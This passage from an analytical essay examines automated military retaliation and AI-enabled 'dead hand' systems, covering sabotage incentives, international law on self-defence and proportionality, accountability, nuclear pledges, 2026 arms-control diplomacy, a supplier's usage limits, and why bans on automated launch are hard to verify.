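Suppose a peaceful state thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the owner will one day use the enforcer to dominate it, at a loss of 500 units. Its expected loss is 50. The state would lose 15 units by sabotaging the enforcer during construction, but the attempt would have a 60 per cent chance of working and so would reduce its expected loss by 30. Once the enforcer is running, sabotage might work only 5 per cent of the time, reducing the expected loss by 2.5, and would bring a punishment of 200. The state is therefore better off attempting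 sabotage during construction, because a later attempt would leave it worse off than doing nothing.

Mutual assured AI malfunction rests on similar reasoning. Building the enforcer secretly would delay an attack on it, but a rival that discovered the project late might panic and bomb it.

Baruch's timetable created a similar problem because the Soviet Union would have had to open its uranium mines to the authority while the United States was still the only country with atomic bombs. A state asked to accept an unfinished enforcer would likewise want to know what would protect it in the meantime.

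Shared ownership could help. If it cut the chance of misuse from 10 per cent to 2 per cent, the peaceful state's expected loss would fall to 10 units. Sabotage would then cost 15 units and save only 6, so the state would leave the enforcer alone. But a state planning a conquest worth 40 units, which the enforcer would prevent, would still gain 24 on average from sabotage, and more if it also feared misuse. Until the enforcer was ready, its builders would need ordinary armed forces to protect it from such states.

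## What law and agreements say about automated retaliation

No treaty deals specifically with automated retaliation, whether by a world enforcer or by one threatened country. The river president's system would come under the general rules on when a state may use force and how it may fight. Governments wrote those rules with human decision-makers in mind.

Suppose three of the neighbour's divisions cross the river. Nine minutes later, without human review, the system sends 2,000 drones to attack the neighbour's air bases, its power grid, and fuel depots 600 kilometres behind the border.

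### Whether the counterstrike counts as self-defence

The UN Charter forbids states from threatening or using force against one another, but Article 51 preserves a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality* (Roscini, 2026) explains that the International Court of Justice reserves the term "armed attack" for force of serious scale and effects. An invasion by three divisions would clearly qualify, but forty soldiers seizing a customs post might not. The United States treats any illegal use of force as an armed attack, so whoever decides what triggers an automated retaliation system has to choose between these interpretations.

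The force must also be necessary. Kleczkowska (2023), in *Autonomous Weapons and the Right to Self-Defence*, divides necessity into three tests: the state had no peaceful way to halt the attack, it responded promptly, and its purpose was genuinely defensive. With tanks already across the river, the president's response easily passes the first two. The third is harder because the president announced the strikes as punishment. Bombing the air bases could ground the planes covering the crossing, and burning the depots could leave the tanks without fuel in a few days. But blacking out the neighbour's cities would mostly make its people suffer.

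The law of self-defence allows a state to halt and repel an attack, so it fits deterrence by denial much better than deterrence by punishment. Announcing that a system will retaliate automatically may itself be illegal, because the International Court of Justice said in 1996 that threatening to use force is unlawful if using it would be unlawful.

Lawyers measure proportionality either by comparing the damage done by the response with the damage done by the attack, or by considering how much force it takes to stop the attack. Kleczkowska cites two judgments that bear on the president's case. In 2003 the court found that the United States had acted disproportionately when it destroyed two Iranian frigates and several other vessels and aircraft after a mine damaged one American warship. In 2005 it said that Uganda's capture of airports and towns hundreds of kilometres inside Congo did not seem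 proportionate to a series of cross-border raids. Strikes on depots 600 kilometres away would look similarly disproportionate if the neighbour had only raided a customs post, but they would be easier to defend if the depots were supplying three divisions.

Timing matters most for a dead hand, which may respond after the attack has ended. Roscini writes that if no further attacks are foreseeable, the victim may still respond within a reasonable time, but a strike after that is a prohibited reprisal. The legal scholar Yoram Dinstein disagrees and would allow armed reprisals meant to deter rather than merely punish. Under Roscini's rule, most of the president's drones would probably strike in time, but cyber agents that began attacking three weeks after a ceasefire would be too late.

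A system that fires before an attack arrives may be lawful if the attack has already begun. Kleczkowska regards automatic missile defences such as Israel's Iron Dome as indisputably legal, because a missile in flight is an attack under way, but argues that states should not use autonomous weapons to strike first against an expected attack, because the legal standard is vague and the weapons are unpredictable. The president's system should therefore not respond to divisions still massing on the far bank.

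The law is less clear on nuclear retaliation. In the same 1996 opinion, the court could not decide whether a state could lawfully use nuclear weapons when its survival was at stake.

### Distinction, precautions and reprisals

A state that is entitled to defend itself must still obey the laws of armed conflict. Under the rule of distinction, it may attack only military targets, such as an air base. Parts of a power grid may also be military targets if they supply military radars, but the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the military advantage.

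The International Committee of the Red Cross warns in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that people who use autonomous weapons probably won't know who or what the weapons will strike, or when and where. The president's target list has this weakness, because an engineer might have added a hangar to it in March, and by September the neighbour might be housing flood victims there.

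The rule on precautions is the hardest to follow with a system that nobody can recall. Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a party must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that civilian losses would be excessive. Many lawful weapons cannot be recalled either, but a missile flies for minutes, while the president's drones might keep attacking for four days. In that time, the president could learn about the flood victims and be unable to stop the drones.

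The president might try to justify the blackout as a belligerent reprisal, an act that would normally break the laws of war, committed to make an enemy stop breaking them. Customary law allows this only in response to a serious violation, after a warning and as a last resort. The reprisal must be proportionate, be decided at the highest level of government, and end once the enemy complies. Additional Protocol I also bans reprisals against civilians and civilian property outright, although the United States has not joined it. The president could say that switching on the system was a decision at the highest level, but that decision came before the neighbour had violated anything.

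Planners could settle parts of each legal test before a war, but every test also depends on facts that nobody knows until the attack.

| Legal test | What planners could settle in advance | What depends on the facts at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Armed attack | How many troops must cross, and how far | Whether they are invading or lost |
| Necessity | A rule to send a warning and wait for a reply | Whether the neighbour is already pulling back |
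| Proportionality | Limits on drones, range and duration | How much force would stop this attack |
| Distinction | A list of military targets | Who and what is there now |
| Precautions | Small warheads, routes that avoid towns | Whether to cancel a strike in progress |
| Reprisal | Who has to approve it | Whether the enemy ignored a warning, or has since complied |

Roscini doubts that programmers could translate the rules of necessity and proportionality into code, because both are abstract and depend heavily on context. Kleczkowska sees no legal reason to rule out autonomous weapons in advance, but agrees that they may break both rules because their designers cannot foresee every situation. On either view, a narrower system would be easier to defend legally. If the drones could attack only air bases, and only for six hours, fewer facts could change after the president switched them on.

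### Whether anyone is responsible

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that a war can be just only if somebody can take responsibility for the deaths in it, and that nobody can do so for deaths caused by autonomous weapons. In his view, the programmers are not responsible if they warned their customers that the machine might act unexpectedly, and the commander who deployed it is not responsible because he could not control its choices. Punishing the machine would be meaningless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow compared such weapons to child soldiers, who act on their own but are not fully responsible for what they do, and concluded that using them is unethical.

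*The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro, 2026) argues that autonomous weapons weaken accountability, which has long deterred people from harmful acts.

In Kleczkowska's account of the law, the machine carries out choices that people made when they programmed it and switched it on, so those choices determine whether its actions are lawful. Ordinary weapons malfunction too, and people commit crimes with weapons they fully control. A state is also liable for what its armed forces do, regardless of which official was at fault.

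This reply works well for the river president, who announced the system in person and ordered engineers to turn it on. It works less well if an AI agent does something that no test revealed, such as causing a blackout in a third country. That country could demand compensation from the president's government. But a criminal court usually needs proof that the accused meant to do harm or knew it would happen, so there might be nobody to convict.

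If an automated system attacks by mistake, the government's liability is uncertain. Lawyers disagree about whether a state breaks the UN Charter when it uses force because it honestly and reasonably, but wrongly, believes it is under attack. If such a mistake is an excuse, a court would have to ask whether the government had tested the system properly, because no official would have formed a belief about the supposed attack.

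In *Lethal autonomous weapons and jus ad bellum proportionality*, Roff (2015) argues that even the clearest war of self-defence would be wrong if a state fought it with autonomous weapons, partly because they would damage the prospects for a peaceful settlement. This is persuasive if drones keep burning an invading neighbour's depots after it offers to withdraw, but much less so if they sink its landing craft and stop when the crossing stops.

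### Existing pledges and rules

Governments have made several promises about machines and the use of force, most of them about nuclear weapons.

| Commitment | What it covers | Nuclear only? | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| French, British and American principles, 2022 | Human control of nuclear decisions | yes | no, it is a political pledge |
| US–China statement, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | yes | no, it is a political pledge |
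| US nuclear planning guidance, 2024 | A human in the loop for actions critical to starting or ending nuclear use | yes | only inside the government, which can change it |
| US defence act, December 2024 | AI should not compromise the need for human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions | yes | it is law, but only a statement of policy |
| Pentagon Directive 3000.09, January 2023 | Testing, review and human judgement for autonomous weapons | no | only inside the Pentagon |
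| UN Charter and laws of armed conflict | All use of force | no | yes |

Erskine and Miller take the nuclear pledges as evidence of an international consensus that humans must decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and they see very little inclination anywhere to automate that decision fully. The American guidance is unusual because it covers decisions to end nuclear use as well as to start it. The US–China statement covers only the decision to use the weapons, so it would allow an AI to detect an attack, identify the attacker and draw up options for responding.

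In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) call the progress modest and China's agreement a valuable first step. Russia and North Korea joined neither of the two international pledges, and North Korea threatens automatic launch in its own law.

The nuclear pledges would not cover the president's drones or cyber agents. The Pentagon's directive covers conventional weapons. Under the 2023 version, an autonomous weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator. Such a rule would have prevented the four-day war. But the Pentagon may waive the senior review that the directive requires when it has an urgent military need, and the White House ordered a revision of the directive in June 2026.

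### Diplomacy in 2026

Most negotiations concern weapons that choose targets during a war. Erskine and Miller describe the decision to start a war as a blind spot in international regulation, though they see a few signs of change. In 2024, 61 states supported a non-binding text from a summit in Seoul on responsible military AI. The text mentioned the risk that AI could make conflict more likely, and it referred to the UN Charter as well as the laws of war.

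The next summit in that series, known as REAIM, took place in Spain in February 2026. Hiebert reports in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* that only 35 of the 85 participating countries signed the summit's declaration, *Pathways to Action*. The United States, China, Russia and Israel did not sign it, although the United States had signed the Seoul text and China had endorsed the one from the first summit in 2023.

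The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and works by consensus. According to a United Nations transcript, an expert group adopted its report on autonomous weapons on 4 September. A review conference in Geneva in November had to decide what to do next. A clear majority wanted to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was weakened. By Thursday evening, every operative part was in brackets because states still disputed it. By about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the majority had given up the promise of a binding treaty and asked only to "negotiate" an instrument that would include prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to those words too. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the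 text no longer mentioned prohibitions or restrictions.

The experts have 2027 and 2028 to write the instrument, and states will decide afterwards whether it is binding. Their previous task was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", according to UNODA (2025), the UN's disarmament office. They may now write a whole text, but any single state can still block it.

Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the conference's Swiss president called this a significant step forward. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported such rules or were open to negotiating them.

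The United States favoured voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. According to bdnews24 (2026), other states replied that the law puts duties on governments and people, not on machines, which leaves gaps in accountability. Existing law answers some questions about the river case, such as whether the president may black out cities as a punishment. But it sets no maximum rate at which a classifier that a government connects to 2,000 drones may mistake a flood for an invasion.

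Jurist's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) reports that the UN and the Red Cross want a treaty banning weapons whose effects the operator cannot predict and weapons that target people. The first ban might cover the president's system if an AI agent picks the targets. The second would not cover drones that attack depots, even if the attack started a war.

Nobel laureates and other experts met at the Vatican and announced a separate declaration at Rome's city hall on 16 July 2026 (Clarke, *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*, 2026). The declaration, *Humanity at the Threshold* (Global Nobel Laureates Assembly, 2026), demands that no automated system ever make the final decision to launch a nuclear weapon. It calls for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, but does not define "reckless". It also urges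 nuclear states to give leaders more time to decide and to abandon plans for launching on warning or retaliating promptly. These changes would weaken one of the main arguments for automation.

In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) accepts the principle of a human in the loop but considers it insufficient, because states have not agreed what it means or how to enforce it. A commander could satisfy the principle by choosing among responses that an algorithm had written.

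### A limit set by a supplier

In early 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused to license its Claude models for fully autonomous lethal weapons until the models could be trusted not to fire on civilians or friendly soldiers. Diplomats had not set such a limit. Anthropic also refused to allow the models to be used for mass surveillance inside the United States. The Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose and did not accept that a supplier could decide which missions were off limits.

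On 27 February the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which barred the company from business with military contractors. The Pentagon gave itself six months to remove Claude from its systems. Hiebert cites reports that American forces were using Claude in operations in Iran within hours of the announcement. OpenAI agreed to a replacement deal the same day, and the head of its robotics team resigned in protest. Legal experts expected the case against Anthropic to fail in court, but by then the Pentagon had switched to other suppliers.

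OpenAI's head of national security said that the company's deal lets the Pentagon use its models only through OpenAI's cloud service, so nobody can build them into weapons or sensors. This would rule out the models for a dead hand that had to work after an enemy cut the network. But it might not stop a model in the cloud from deciding that an invasion had begun and passing that decision to other software.

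A company can therefore delay a government or make it change suppliers, but it can do little more when a competitor will take the contract. The river president might not need a supplier's permission, because engineers can download an openly available model and run it on the country's own computers.

### Why a ban on automated launch is hard to verify

Arms-control inspectors usually count physical objects. New START, the American-Russian treaty that expired in February 2026, allowed up to 18 inspections a year, in which inspectors could check how many warheads a missile carried. An automatic launch mode may be a few lines of software, which a satellite can't photograph, and the missiles look the same whether a person or a program gives the launch order.

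To check whether a state has automated its retaliation, inspectors would have to examine its nuclear command system. This is among a nuclear state's most closely guarded secrets, since anyone who understood the system might learn how to disable it. The inspectors' findings could also be out of date within hours. Under Lowther and McGiffin's design, for example, a president could switch to automatic mode during a crisis, when inspectors would probably not be allowed in. A state would have much the same difficulty proving that its missiles are automated as proving that they are not.

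Even if a treaty required an officer to turn a key before a launch, inspectors who watched an exercise might not learn whether officers ever refuse or have time to refuse.

Kimball suggests that nuclear states regularly report how they use AI in nuclear operations and allow independent audits. They could also discuss automated "firebreaks", which would block AI actions that could lead to nuclear escalation. These measures would help a government that wants to avoid accidents, but would not expose one that lied to the auditors.

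A treaty is easier to verify if it restricts hardware instead of software. If a state stores its warheads 50 kilometres from its missiles, no program can launch them, and inspectors can check the storage site. But a country that fears losing its weapons in a surprise attack will not want to store warheads and missiles separately.

A ban could also forbid governments from announcing automated retaliation, since any violation would be public. This rule would not cover a secret system like Perimeter.

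### Options short of a verified ban

Declarations are the easiest agreements to reach. The other nuclear states could join the US–China statement, and all of them could extend it to decisions about ending a nuclear war and launching conventional strikes deep inside another country. Nobody could check whether they kept their word, but officers and engineers ordered to automate a launch could point to a public promise against it.

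Domestic law is stronger where courts and legislatures can restrain a leader, and it does not restrain a dictator. UVA Law's *Using Artificial Intelligence in Warfare Creates Constitutional Concerns, Argues Professor* reports that the legal scholar Ashley Deeks wants Congress to pass a law requiring strong oversight of machines that could start a war. Such a law could also reassure rivals, since a government would usually need a public vote to repeal it.

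Agreements about incidents avoid much of the verification problem because each side can see whether the other has complied. The president and the neighbour could agree to keep uncrewed aircraft two kilometres from the middle of the river. They could also promise to report within ten minutes any weapon that fired without an order. If a drone crossed the line, the other side's radar would show it. Such an agreement wouldn't prevent a deliberate invasion, but it could prevent an accidental exchange of fire between the two countries' machines.

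Sanctions are less promising. Governments would first have to show that a state had automated its retaliation, which is easy only if the state has announced it. They could try to cut off its supply of parts, but the state might need only cheap civilian computers like those in Russia's autonomous drones. A country that fears conquest will also tolerate considerable economic hardship. And the states best able to impose sanctions include several that refused to sign even a non-binding declaration in Spain.

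Protecting a country's ability to strike back reduces the pressure to automate and requires no trust between rivals. But it does not make a leader's resolve more believable, which is what the river president needs. To show resolve, the president could use drones that defend the river automatically, which the law of self-defence readily allows, and keep strikes on distant depots under human control.
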